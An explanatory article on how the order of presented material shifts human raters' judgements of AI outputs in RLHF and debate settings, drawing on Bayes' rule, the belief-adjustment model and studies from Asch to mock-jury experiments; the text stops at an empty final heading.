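# Order effects in the evidence shown to human raters of AI outputs

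## What is an order effect in the rating of AI outputs?

An order effect is a difference in judgement caused by the order in which the same material is presented. Psychologists have looked for such effects in jurors, survey respondents and people forming an impression of a stranger. They matter for AI because developers train many systems on the judgements of raters, who are people who score, compare or label AI outputs. A rater reads one response before the other, sees one argument first and another last, and judges the fortieth item of a session after thirty-nine others. If a different order would have produced a different label, the label reflects the order as well as the output.

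### From a rating to a trained system

Ratings have most of their influence through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Nathan Lambert, divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect preference labels, each a record of which output a rater judged better, and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores any response. Last, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. No person needs to read the responses in this last step, because the reward model scores them.

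Many interfaces offer a graded scale, for instance five points from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce the answer to a binary signal before training. This discards how strongly the rater preferred one response. The winning response may also be poor, since it only has to look better than the one shown beside it.

The standard reward model builds on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns pairwise choices into quality scores. If d is the gap between the two scores, response A's minus response B's, the probability that a rater picks A is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training finds the scores that make the raters' choices most likely. The basic formula has no term for which response the rater read first. Suppose two responses are equally good, every rater sees A first, and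 six raters in ten pick whichever response comes first. The best-fitting gap is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 in A's favour, and nothing in the recorded choices distinguishes it from a real difference in quality.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, criticize researchers for putting much more effort into the later links of this chain than into checking whether the labels measure preferences at all. They count presentation order among the features that a model should not learn. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the related possibility that the conditions of the work change the rater during annotation, and that the resulting distortion persists through reward modelling and later training.

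Many teams now get these labels from AI judges instead of people, and according to Lambert the exact balance of human and AI labels behind the latest models is unknown. AI judges also have order effects, which may differ from those of people.

### Four sequences in one job

The widest sequence is the order of items in a working session. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) analysed 44,550 annotations of tweets labelled in batches of 50. They estimated that raters were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet in a batch hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive. The study covered only tweets, but people who mark chatbot replies as harmful or harmless work through batches in much the same way.

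The responses within a single item must appear on the screen in some order. For a survey in *Alignment Tampering* (2026), 20 crowdworkers each picked the best and worst of four responses, labelled A, B, C and D, for each of 50 prompts. AI judges also see responses in some order. When AI judges ranked five responses for *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), a response's chance of being ranked first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its slot, compared with 20% under an even split.

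Raters also see the arguments and facts about a single question in some order. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read a debate between two AI systems about the culprit in a detective story. Participants had to read all six turns in sequence before naming a culprit. They were right 63% of the time when the side defending the true answer spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Some of that gap may come from differences between the stories, because the study used only four, two for each speaking order.

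An order effect can also arise from whether raters see help, such as a summary, a critique or a suggested label, before or after they form a view. The student annotators in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) received labels suggested by a model, such as "Refute", which they could accept or correct. A student who sees "Refute" before making up her mind may judge the text differently from one who sees it afterwards. The order of suggestions within a session may matter too. One hypothesis in *Bias in the Loop* (2025) is that the accuracy of the first three of ten suggestions shapes what people believe about the quality of the rest.

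### Same material, different labels

The test for an order effect is the same in all these settings. Researchers change only the sequence of the material and compare the distributions of labels under the two sequences, meaning the share of raters who choose A or the spread of the scores they give. An order effect is a difference between the two distributions.

Single labels are not enough to show an order effect, because a rater's judgments can vary even when the order stays the same. In one dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, the same person gave the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, ratings of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A rater who changes her verdict when two responses are swapped might therefore have changed it anyway. Comparing groups of raters is more informative if the groups are large. Suppose 58 of 100 raters prefer response A when it comes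 first, and 47 of another 100 prefer it when it comes second. The estimated effect is 11 points, but the standard error is about 7 points, so this would be weak evidence of an order effect.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses a design that fits the definition, presenting each debate in both argument orders, though the results here come from AI judges. Under one of the system prompts, a group of Gemma judges was right 77.0% of the time before the debate. Their accuracy rose to 94.8% when the argument for the correct statement came first and fell to 29.3% when it came second. The accuracy of the corresponding Qwen and Llama groups moved in the same directions, but by less.

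### Why order should not matter

The argument for treating such a difference as a fault relies on Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief given new evidence. In the rule's odds form, the new odds that a claim is true equal the current odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence, which is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

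For example, a rater might start from even odds that an AI system's answer is correct. A citation in the answer checks out, which is four times as likely for a correct answer as for a wrong one, so its likelihood ratio is 4. A critic also raises an objection, which is half as likely for a correct answer as for a wrong one, so its likelihood ratio is 1/2.

| Order of the evidence | At the start | After one item | After both |
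|---|---|---|---|
| Citation, then objection | 1 to 1 (50%) | 4 to 1 (80%) | 2 to 1 (67%) |
| Objection, then citation | 1 to 1 (50%) | 1 to 2 (33%) | 2 to 1 (67%) |

Halfway through, raters in the two orders should disagree sharply, and both are right given what they have read so far. By the end they should agree, because 4 × 1/2 equals 1/2 × 4.

The rule holds even if the two items are not independent, as long as each ratio takes account of everything the rater has already read. Suppose the second critic copies the first. Whichever critic the rater reads first supplies the factor of 1/2, and the other adds nothing, so its ratio is 1. The product is the same in either order.

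Jacobs (2025), in *Commutativity of Probabilistic Belief Revision*, contrasts this property with the human mind, which is very sensitive to the order in which it receives information. Hanson, in *Evidence Order Bias*, argues that a rational legal judge should not care which party presents its evidence first. He accepts small random influences, provided that beliefs do not, on average, depend on order in substantial and predictable ways. The same standard is sensible for raters of AI outputs.

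A modest departure from Bayes' rule is enough to make the order matter. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* models people who give too little weight to what they believed before the latest item. If that weight is one half, the rater takes the square root of the current odds before each multiplication. The rater who reads the citation first goes to 4 to 1, then to 2 × 1/2, which is even odds. The rater who reads the objection first ends at about 2.8 to 1, or 74%. In both orders the later item has too much influence.

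Underweighting the evidence itself does not produce an order effect. A rater who takes the square root of every likelihood ratio, but gives the earlier odds full weight, finishes at about 1.4 to 1 in either order, when the correct odds are 2 to 1. So a rater can pass every test for order effects and still judge poorly.

### When order is part of the evidence

Under Bayes' rule, the order of evidence doesn't affect the conclusion if the evidence stays the same, but reordering sometimes changes the evidence. In the detective debates of Liu and colleagues, the last two turns are rebuttals that respond to the opposing side's arguments. A rebuttal placed before the argument it answers takes on a different meaning or becomes incomprehensible, so a reader who judges that version differently has not made a mistake. Caticha (2008), in *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics*, explains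 more generally that order doesn't matter when neither piece of information revises the other or makes it obsolete. Corrections, retractions and updated figures don't meet this condition because they are meant to revise or replace earlier information.

Order can also change how readers interpret ordinary prose. Jacobs gives the pair "Alice is sick" and "Bob visits Alice". In that order, Bob seems kind. If the sentences are reversed, a reader may wonder whether Bob made Alice sick. The pair is logically the same in either order, but readers take sequence as a hint about cause, and writers usually intend them to.

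A similar effect can occur between questions. *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* (Moreira et al., 2021) models each question as a small experiment in which respondents reflect on their own beliefs. If a respondent already thinks that two questions are related, working through one changes the beliefs she brings to the other, and an order effect appears even though every step follows Bayes' rule.

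A harder case is evidence that leaves a rater unsure of what she saw. Philosophers handle it with Jeffrey's rule, which lets an experience move the probability of a statement to a new value short of certainty. Suppose a first look at a citation leaves a rater 70% sure that it is genuine, and a second look leaves her 40% sure. She ends at 40%, but if the two numbers were swapped she would end at 70%. The rule therefore appears to depend on order, and *Meta-analysis of Bayesian analyses* (2019) treats it as well known that in general it does. The philosopher Marc Lange replied, in an argument that Cassell (2019) revisits in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism*, that this is no defect, because reversing the numbers does not reverse the experiences behind them. The 40% already includes whatever the first look contributed, and the same second look, taken first, might well have produced a different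 figure. A test for order effects in raters therefore has to change the order in which they read the evidence, since reordering the ratings they gave along the way would not show whether reading order matters.

Raters can also learn from early items. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, studied people who scored machine translations on a 100-point slider with almost no guidance, and they point out that such raters need time to calibrate their scale. A rater who has seen one terrible translation and one excellent one has a better idea of what a 60 should mean. If her scores shift as a result, she has learned something about the task, but the dataset still has a problem because two equally good translations now have different scores depending on when she rated them.

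### Names for the patterns

A primacy effect is an order effect in which earlier material counts for more, and a recency effect is one in which later material does. *Learning about causal relations that change over time* describes the textbook case of primacy, in which people judge a stranger more favourably when a list of personality traits puts the good ones before the bad ones. Both effects occur, and the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn built their belief-adjustment model to predict which one will appear.

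Anchoring occurs when a rater's final judgement shifts towards a value or verdict they saw earlier, even an irrelevant one. A suggested label could easily act as an anchor.

Contrast and assimilation are two ways an item can affect the judgement of the next one. Contrast pushes that judgement away from the earlier item, as when a very tall person makes everyone else look short. Assimilation pulls it towards the earlier item. In another example from Beck and colleagues, one unethical politician makes other politicians seem less ethical. The *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop* (2021) gives an example of contrast in labelling work, in which labellers pick out paella pans from a list of products. After a run of items unrelated to kitchens, they are more likely to mistake an ordinary saucepan for a paella pan than if they saw it among real paella pans.

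Position bias is a tendency to choose the response in a given slot, such as the first or the left one, whatever its quality. It overlaps with primacy because most people who read English start on the left. But a rater who reads the right-hand response first and still favours the left one, whatever it contains, shows position bias without primacy.

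## When does the first piece of evidence count more, and when the last?

Psychologists had found both primacy and recency effects long before people began rating AI outputs. In 1925 Frederick Hansen Lund had college students read a document defending one side of a controversial issue, then a second document defending the other. The document they read first had more influence on their opinions, whichever side it took. Lund proposed a general law of primacy in persuasion, and other researchers largely accepted it until 1950, when Cromwell reported that arguments were more effective when they came later.

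Further experiments gave conflicting results. In 1957, the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale published a book on the order of arguments. According to the encyclopedia article *Primacy/Recency Effects*, many persuasion experiments found primacy, others found recency, and some found neither. Studies of mock jurors also had conflicting results. Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, cite work from 1985 in which participants were more likely to acquit when the defence presented its case early. They also cite a 1959 experiment in which participants gave a series of judgements as the evidence came in, and later evidence counted for more.

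### Asch's lists of traits

The textbook case of primacy comes from Solomon Asch's *Forming Impressions of Personality* (1946). Asch read students a list of words describing a person, with about five seconds between words, and then read the list again. The students wrote a short sketch of the person and chose fitting words from a checklist. In one experiment, 34 students heard "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious", and another 24 heard the same six words in reverse order.

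Most of the first group described an able person whose faults did not outweigh his merits, while most of the second described someone whose difficulties got in the way of his abilities. Asch thought that the first words set a direction and that listeners interpreted the later words to fit it. An impulsive man seemed to know his own mind when "intelligent" came first, but maladjusted when "envious" did. On this account, the early words change what the later words mean, rather than just getting more of the listener's attention.

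Asch also read both versions to another 24 students, with the unfavourable words first. After hearing the second version, 14 said their impression had changed and 10 said it had not. Some of the 10 explained that they had waited for the whole list before making up their minds. The point at which people form a judgement may therefore matter as much as what they hear first.

In another of Asch's experiments, 52 students heard the first three words as a description of one person and the last three as a description of another, and gave their impressions after each set. Asch then told them that all six words described the same man. Thirty-two of the 52 had trouble forming a single impression, compared with 9 of 24 students who had heard the six words in one run. Many in the larger group said that the two halves contradicted each other. The design doesn't isolate the effect of stopping to judge,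 because these students had also believed that they were hearing about two people. Still, the words were harder to combine once students had formed a separate impression of each half.

Asch's groups were small, and much of his evidence consists of quoted sketches. FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality*, an entry in a database of replications, records a later study that found a small primacy effect. This gives some support for the direction of Asch's result, but not for a large effect.

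### A week's delay between two sides

Norman Miller and Donald Campbell showed in 1959 that the same material could produce primacy, recency or neither, depending on the timing. They edited the transcript of a damages trial over a defective vaporizer (also described in LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects*), putting all the material for the plaintiff in one block and all the material for the defendant in another. Participants received the two blocks in either order, back to back or a week apart, and gave their judgement either straight after the second block or a week later.

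| Time between the two sides | Time before the judgement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | No clear order effect |
| None | One week | Primacy |
| One week | None | Recency |
| One week | One week | No clear order effect |

Memory explains the recency result. People forget quickly at first and more slowly later, so after a week's gap between the two sides, the first has faded while the second is fresh. Forgetting doesn't explain the primacy result, because when participants read both sides together and judge them a week later, both have faded by similar amounts. The first side must already have had some advantage, which the fresh memory of the second side had hidden.

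Most raters of AI outputs read the material and judge it in one sitting, as in the top row of the table, so forgetting over days can't explain much of how order affects their judgments. A theory of these effects has to describe how a person combines evidence over a few minutes.

### The belief-adjustment model

Hogarth and Einhorn published such a theory in 1992. In their model a person always holds a current belief, which serves as an anchor, and adjusts it as new evidence arrives. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, give the rule for a single adjustment, which in words is:

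new belief = old belief + weight × (value of the evidence − reference point)

Belief runs from 0 (certainty that a statement is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). The reference point depends on what the person is judging, so the model has two modes.

Evaluation mode applies when the person is testing a statement, such as "this answer is correct". Each item counts for the statement or against it, with a value between −1 and +1, and the reference point is 0. The weight depends on the direction of the evidence. For evidence against the statement, the weight equals the old belief. For evidence in favour, it equals 1 minus the old belief. If "strength" means the size of the value without its sign, the rule becomes:

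- for supporting evidence, new belief = old belief + (1 − old belief) × strength;
- for opposing evidence, new belief = old belief − old belief × strength.

Supporting evidence therefore closes a fraction of the gap between the current belief and certainty, while opposing evidence removes a fraction of the current belief. An objection of strength 0.6 lowers a belief of 0.9 by 0.54, but lowers a belief of 0.2 by only 0.12. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, state the hypothesis that the same disconfirming information has a greater impact when the anchor, or current belief, is larger. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, call this a contrast or surprise effect, which also means that positive information adds less to a belief that is already high.

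### Why the later item wins

Suppose a rater starts at 0.5 and sees one item worth +0.6 and another worth −0.6. These could again be a citation that supports an AI system's answer and a critic's objection to that answer.

| Order | Start | After the first item | After the second item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support, then objection | 0.50 | 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.32 |
| Objection, then support | 0.50 | 0.50 − 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.68 |

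The two items are equally strong, but the rater ends up siding with whichever came last, because the first item increases the effect of the second. Once the citation has raised the belief to 0.80, the objection lowers it by more than it would have if shown first.

Under Bayes' rule, she would end at 0.5 in both orders. Starting from 0.5, supporting evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises her belief to 0.8, as in the table, and an objection with a ratio of 1/4 returns it to 0.5. A drop from 0.8 to 0.32 would require an objection about twice as strong, with a ratio of roughly 1/8.5. So the first adjustment in this example is correct by Bayes' rule, and the whole error comes from overreaction to the second item.

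The size of the gap follows from the formula. Let b be the starting belief, p the strength of the supporting item and q the strength of the opposing one. If the support comes first, the belief rises to b + (1 − b)p, and the objection then multiplies it by 1 − q:

support first: (b + p − bp)(1 − q)

If the objection comes first, the belief falls to b(1 − q), and the support then closes a fraction p of the remaining distance to 1:

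support last: b(1 − q) + p − bp(1 − q)

Subtracting the first result from the second removes every term that contains b and leaves p − p(1 − q) = pq. The gap is the product of the two strengths, here 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

Because b has dropped out, the gap doesn't depend on what the rater believed at the start. A sceptic who begins at 0.1 finishes at 0.256 in one order and 0.616 in the other, again a difference of 0.36. Weak evidence produces much smaller gaps. Two items of strength 0.2 on opposite sides differ by only 0.04 between the orders. Consistent with this, *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) predicts from the model that recency should grow as conflicting items lie further apart in value.

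The order of two items on the same side does not affect the final belief. Each supporting item multiplies the remaining distance to certainty by 1 minus its strength, and the order of multiplication is irrelevant. From 0.5, items of +0.6 and +0.3 reduce that distance to 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.14, so the belief ends at 0.86 either way. Objections work the same way, except that each multiplies the belief itself by 1 minus its strength. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990), which applies the model to accountants checking a company's books, gives as one of its main implications that order has no effect when all the evidence is positive or all of it is negative.

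These examples assume full sensitivity, meaning that the person responds to the whole strength of each item. The model also allows for lower sensitivity. A rater who responds to only half of each item's strength behaves as though the items were worth +0.3 and −0.3, and her gap shrinks to 0.09, a quarter of the original. The order of the items therefore affects her much less, but she also judges strong evidence less accurately.

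If sensitivity is constant, this formula can't produce primacy. The product of two strengths is never negative, so when two items conflict, the later one always counts more. Asch's result must come from another part of the model or from something outside it.

### Estimating a quantity

Estimation mode applies when a person judges an amount, such as how helpful a response is on a scale from 0 to 100. Each piece of evidence implies a value, and the person compares that value with her current estimate, which serves as the reference point. She then moves her estimate part of the way towards the new value, much like updating a running average.

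The effect of order depends on how far the rater moves her score toward the value of each new item. If she moves all the way to the first, half of the way to the second and a third of the way to the third, her final score is the average of the three values, and the order makes no difference. If she moves half of the way every time, the last item counts most in her final score.

This mode can also produce an order effect when all the evidence is favourable. Suppose a rater starts at 50 and always moves halfway toward the score that each new feature of a response suggests. One feature suggests 80 and another suggests 60. If she notices the better feature first, she goes to 65 and then down to 62.5. In the other order, she goes to 55 and then up to 67.5. The rule that evidence on one side produces no order effect applies to evaluation mode, and a developer shouldn't rely on it when raters score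 quality.

In the example, the feature worth 60 is mildly favorable, yet it lowers the estimate of a rater who is already at 65. In evaluation mode, a supporting item can only raise the belief. The same mildly favorable feature could therefore help a response when the rater is deciding whether it is acceptable, and hurt it when she is deciding how good it is.

Barnett and colleagues argue that weak support may backfire for a different reason, which is that people take account of who chose the evidence. In their experiment, 723 participants judged whether five hidden sticks were longer or shorter on average than five inches. They first said which sticks they would expect a contestant to show. A contestant with a known interest in one answer, who could see all the sticks, then revealed one. The 485 participants who expected the strongest available stick counted a weak one against the contestant,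 giving an average judgement of 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral and higher numbers favoured the contestant. The other 238 averaged 50.1.

Their reasoning is sensible, since a contestant with a better stick would probably have shown it. But it is hard to fit into the belief-adjustment model, which takes the value of each item as an input and has no term for the presenter's motives. Asch's lists raise the same difficulty, because the value of "impulsive" seemed to depend on the words before it. In both cases, a researcher who assigned each item a fixed value in advance would misjudge its effect. The problem is likely to be worse for arguments between opponents than for unrelated facts, because each side selects its points and readers know it.

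### One judgement at the end

The calculations so far describe step-by-step judgement, in which a person states a belief after each item. In end-of-sequence judgement, the person states one belief after seeing everything. Hogarth and Einhorn proposed that people then tend to anchor on the first item, form an overall impression of the rest, and adjust once for that impression.

People who start from the first piece of evidence and adjust for later pieces often adjust too little, which can produce primacy, where the first piece counts more. Suppose a rater has no initial opinion of a response, and one point about it suggests a score of 80 while another suggests 20. She starts at the score the first point suggests and moves, say, a third of the way towards the second. She ends at 60 if the good point came first and at 40 if it came last, although the average is 50 in both cases. Moving less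 than half the distance gives primacy, moving exactly half gives no order effect, and moving more than half gives recency, where the last piece counts more.

The more material follows the anchor, the further a rater has to move from the anchor toward the average of that material. With two points, moving halfway from the first to the second gives the correct average. Suppose instead that six points alternate between 80 and 20, starting with 80. The last five average 44, so the rater has to move five sixths of the way from 80 to 44 to reach the true average of 50. If she moves only halfway, she ends at 62, and she would have ended at 38 had the series started with 20.

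Asch's experiment fits this account fairly well. His lists were short, the items were single words, and the students wrote their sketches at the end. The students who said they had held back their judgement until the list was complete also reported no change when he reversed it, as expected if they had not anchored on the first word. His own explanation, that early words alter the meaning of later ones, also fits the results. Measuring only the final impression could not distinguish the two explanations.

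### The predictions

Response mode, task complexity and the amount of new evidence determine the expected order effect, according to Kóbor, Kardos and colleagues (2021) in *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience*. Qiao and Lagnado give the predictions for response mode and complexity when the evidence points in both directions.

| When the person judges | Short series, simple task | Complex task |
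|---|---|---|
| After each item | Recency | Recency |
| Once, at the end | Primacy | Recency |

Complexity changes only the bottom row. In a simple task, people can keep all the items in mind and combine them at the end. A complex task, such as deciding a legal case, strains memory too much for that. According to Qiao and Lagnado, Hogarth and Einhorn expected people to save effort by updating as they go, even if nobody asks for a judgement until the end. They would then rely on the latest material, which is easiest to recall, and this would again produce a recency effect.

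The length of a series matters because people may pay less attention to new items as they tire or as their opinions settle. If the rater in the earlier example, who sees items worth +0.6 and −0.6, responds fully to the first item but registers only half of the second, she ends on the side of the first, even though she judges step by step. She goes to 0.80 and then to 0.56 if the support comes first, and to 0.20 and then to 0.44 if the objection comes first. Sensitivity to new items has more time to fall in a long series, so long series should push judgements towards primacy.

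The two effects cancel at a point between these cases. If the rater registers 62.5% of the second item, she finishes at exactly 0.50 in both orders. An experiment would then show no order effect, even though she is both overreacting to contrast and losing attention. A null result in one task is therefore weak evidence that another task will also have no order effect, because the balance between the two tendencies may differ.

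The older findings only partly fit the table. Asch's lists belong in the bottom left cell and showed the predicted primacy. Lund's documents are harder to place. A document that argues one side of a controversy is much more complex than an adjective, and the model predicts recency for complex material, but Lund found primacy. Miller and Campbell's trial was also complex, but participants who read both sides back to back and judged immediately showed no clear order effect. The model also has no term for elapsed time, so it can't explain the effect of a week's delay without a theory of memory.

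The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed a rival account of judgements made at the end, in which jurors build a story that explains all the evidence. Jurors judge the story by whether its events fit together, so it should make little difference which side went first. Qiao and Lagnado side with this view. They found that later evidence counted more when people judged a criminal case step by step, but they found no order effect when people judged whole blocks of evidence. Pennington and Hastie did find that order mattered when it made a story easier or harder to construct. Witnesses who appear in the order of the events help a juror more than witnesses grouped by legal issue.

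### Two ways to rate a debate

These ideas lead to different predictions for two common ways of collecting ratings. The figures below are the model's predictions for arguments with invented strengths, not results from any experiment with raters.

The model predicts recency for a rater who moves a slider after every turn of a debate between two AI systems, one defending an answer and the other attacking it. Suppose there are six alternating turns, each of strength 0.3, and she starts at 0.5 with full sensitivity. Her belief in the answer ends at 0.42 if the attacker goes last and at 0.58 if the defender does. The debaters are equally persuasive, so this difference comes only from the order.

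The debate's format should affect the size of the gap. If each side made its three arguments in one block, her belief would end at 0.28 with the defender first and at 0.72 with the defender last. The difference between the orders would be 43 points, compared with 16 when the turns alternate. In a block, three arguments push the belief far in one direction before the opponent can reply, so the reply has a much larger effect. Frequent alternation should therefore limit recency, but it doesn't remove it.

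The slider readings are also likely to swing towards whoever has just spoken. In the alternating debate that the defender opens, the reading is 0.60 after the fifth turn and 0.42 after the sixth. Stopping one turn earlier would reverse the apparent verdict, with no change in the quality of either side's arguments.

The second rater reads the same debate and votes once, at the end. If the debate consists of a few one-line points about a familiar subject, it belongs in the bottom left cell of the table, and the model predicts an advantage for the opening speaker. If the turns are long and refer to a text she has to remember, the task is complex, and the model instead predicts an advantage for the closing speaker. Pennington and Hastie's account would predict neither advantage, as long as she can build a coherent story from both sequences.

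For a single vote, the model's prediction depends on whether the debate counts as complex, but the model gives no threshold between simple and complex tasks. Someone who had already seen the votes could make the prediction fit by calling the debate simple if the first speaker had gained and complex if the last speaker had. To test the prediction fairly, researchers would have to classify the task before collecting any votes. A better test would vary the complexity by using short and long versions of the same arguments, each in both orders, and check whether the advantage moves from the first speaker to the last as the turns get longer.

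## How well have the predictions about evidence order held up?

The belief-adjustment model's prediction of recency in step-by-step judgement has held up fairly well. Its prediction for people who judge a complex case only once, at the end, has a more mixed record. Later experiments suggest that people differ greatly in how much order affects them, and that a minority can account for most of an average order effect.

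### Conflicting evidence

An early test, *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*, appeared a year after the model. The researchers found recency when the evidence conflicted, and the effect grew as the items differed more in value. The model predicts both results. Recency persisted even among participants trained to understand the task and assess each piece of evidence.

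One result did not match the model's prediction. When the same people judged several sequences, the size of the order effect depended mainly on how far apart two items were in value, whether or not they were on the same side. The model allows an order effect between items on the same side only in estimation mode, so the participants may have been estimating an amount when the researchers expected them to be testing a statement.

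Legal cases are a harder test because the evidence is richer and each side tells a story. Qiao and Lagnado wrote a case loosely based on the British murder trial of Sally Clark, with four pieces of evidence for each side. They found recency among the 81 people who judged after every piece. Among the 78 who judged only after each block of four, final estimates did not differ significantly between the orders. Hogarth and Einhorn expected recency in this group too, because a murder case is complex. Qiao and Lagnado accept that their nine-minute task may not have strained memory enough to make people update as they read.

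In Qiao and Lagnado's second experiment, 93 people judged the first side's evidence piece by piece and the second side's as a block. The average estimate of guilt was 61% when the prosecution came last and 55% when the defence came last, a difference that could easily be chance. Qiao and Lagnado conclude that recency depends on judging the latest evidence piece by piece. But their data are also compatible with a true gap of about 15 points, so judging in blocks may reduce recency without removing it.

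Two other teams did find recency with a single judgement at the end. Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025), in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, gave summaries of six real Polish criminal cases to 120 people, 80 of whom were judges, prosecutors or defence attorneys. Each summary had an incriminating half and an exonerating half. Participants rated guilt only at the end for three cases, and after each half for the other three. Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017), in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, described an employee accused of stealing from a company safe. In the larger of their two experiments, 332 people read the evidence one piece at a time and could not go back. About half gave a provisional verdict midway.

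The table gives human participants' average final judgements of guilt. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) reports the means for the Polish cases.

| Case | When people judged | Defence evidence last | Prosecution evidence last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder trial | After every piece | 48% | 67% |
| Polish cases | Once, at the end | 4.5 out of 10 | 5.4 out of 10 |
| Polish cases | After each half | 4.0 out of 10 | 5.8 out of 10 |
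| Theft from the safe | Once, at the end | 54% | 69% |
| Theft from the safe | Provisional verdict, then at the end | 53% | 64% |

Asking for an extra rating roughly doubled the order effect in the Polish cases, from 0.84 to 1.77 points. Asking for a provisional verdict had no such effect in the theft case. Wojciechowski and colleagues asked for a rating on a ten-point scale, while Engel and colleagues asked only which way people leaned, but no experiment has tested whether this difference matters.

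The provisional verdicts show how much people's judgments can change with the evidence they have seen. About 60% of those who had seen only incriminating evidence leaned towards guilt, compared with 12% of those who had seen only exonerating evidence. By the end, those who had started with the incriminating evidence gave the lower estimates of guilt.

These effects are large enough to matter but small compared with the differences between people. In the theft case, evidence order and the request for a provisional verdict together explained only about 4% of the variation in estimates. The effect can also be very small when one side's evidence is weak, as the model predicts. Wojciechowski and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment with a strong prosecution case and a weak defence, in which confidence in guilt was 72% when the defence came last and 75% when the prosecution came last.

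Older studies are harder to reconcile with the model. According to Engel and colleagues, Kerstholt and Jackson found in 1998 that people who judged only at the end showed recency only if they had received background information. In 1969 Stone had mock jurors mark a tentative verdict after each side's case and found primacy, which contradicts the model's firmest prediction. But both versions of his mock trial ended with the same forceful speech by the prosecution, which may have weakened the advantage of whichever case came second.

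### Who shows the effect?

Experiments with coloured beads let researchers calculate exactly how far each piece of evidence should move a person's estimate, which nobody can do for legal evidence shown to a juror. In the first experiment of *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, 151 people watched eight beads come out of a hidden box. They knew the box held one of two mixes, such as 60% blue and 40% green or the reverse, and after each bead they estimated how likely each mix was. The researchers compared each sequence with the same sequence in reverse. Final estimates for the correct mix were higher when the beads that pointed to it came late, and the difference between the two orders grew as those beads became more concentrated at one end.

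The researchers explain this as neglect of the prior, the tendency to give earlier beliefs too little weight. Their equation multiplies the logarithm of the current odds by a weight, and a weight of 1 gives the prior its full influence. One of their simulations uses a weight of 0.88. By the eighth bead, the first bead's contribution has been multiplied by that weight seven times, so it has 0.88^7, or about 41%, of the eighth bead's influence.

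Most participants had weights above 0.75, and those with lower weights showed more recency. Some had weights above 1, which make earlier evidence count for more. The researchers found the same overall pattern in a second group, with 91 people in the main sample.

Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, found a sharper division. Participants drew four cards from one of two decks and estimated after each draw which deck it was. Each person saw sequences with three cards of one colour and one of the other, with the odd card in different places. Sarnoff then sorted people statistically into two groups by their answers. With weak evidence, where each deck had a 60–40 split of colours, 14 of 47 people were in the group that overreacted when the odd card came last. With stronger evidence, an 80–20 split, 11 of 48 were.

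With weak evidence, the 14 people gave estimates 38 points lower when the odd card came last than when it came earlier, and they often favoured the wrong deck as a result. The other 33 showed no order effect, so the average gap of about 10 points across everyone describes neither group.

A method designed to find two groups will produce two, so the boundary between them is partly artificial. But some people did seem more prone to order effects than others, since those with a large effect after three cards usually had one after four as well. The true share of such people may be higher than a quarter or a third, because Sarnoff excluded participants who made mistakes in at least half of their decisions, and one of the listed mistakes, ignoring the prior completely, would itself cause recency.

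Preference labels depend partly on how the effect is spread across raters. If every rater's judgement shifts by 10 points, only close decisions will change. If a quarter of the raters shift by 40 points and the rest don't shift, that quarter will also reverse verdicts that should have been clear.

### A sequence and a summary of it

Under Bayes' rule, a person's current belief should sum up everything relevant that she has seen. If she is at 70%, it should not matter whether she got there card by card or was told to start there. Sarnoff tested this by pairing each step of a sequence with a separate question, which gave the same person a starting probability equal or close to the belief she had reached in the sequence. Before seeing a card, she stated what she would believe if it were blue and if it were orange. Sarnoff used the answer for the colour that had come up in the sequence.

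Beliefs built step by step were more extreme. When the fourth card agreed with the majority, estimates were higher in the sequence than in the matched separate question, by 6.9 points with weak evidence and 13.6 points with strong evidence. The separate questions all came later in the session, so practice or tiredness might have contributed, but a comparison between groups gave a similar result. Some people started from even odds, drew one card and moved to exactly 60%, while others started at 60%. Both groups then saw the same three further cards, two of the majority colour and one of the other. Those who had drawn the first card ended with estimates 4 to 9 points higher.

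More extreme estimates were not necessarily less accurate. With weak evidence, the correct answer after three cards of one colour and one of the other was 69%, the same as the average estimate across the different orders.

Sarnoff suggests that people respond to the whole run of cards, which stayed visible on the screen. A blue card and an orange card cancel out, so two blues and an orange should count the same as one blue. But after allowing for differences in their starting beliefs, people gave estimates 4 to 10 points higher when they had seen more cards with the same balance.

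### Rival explanations

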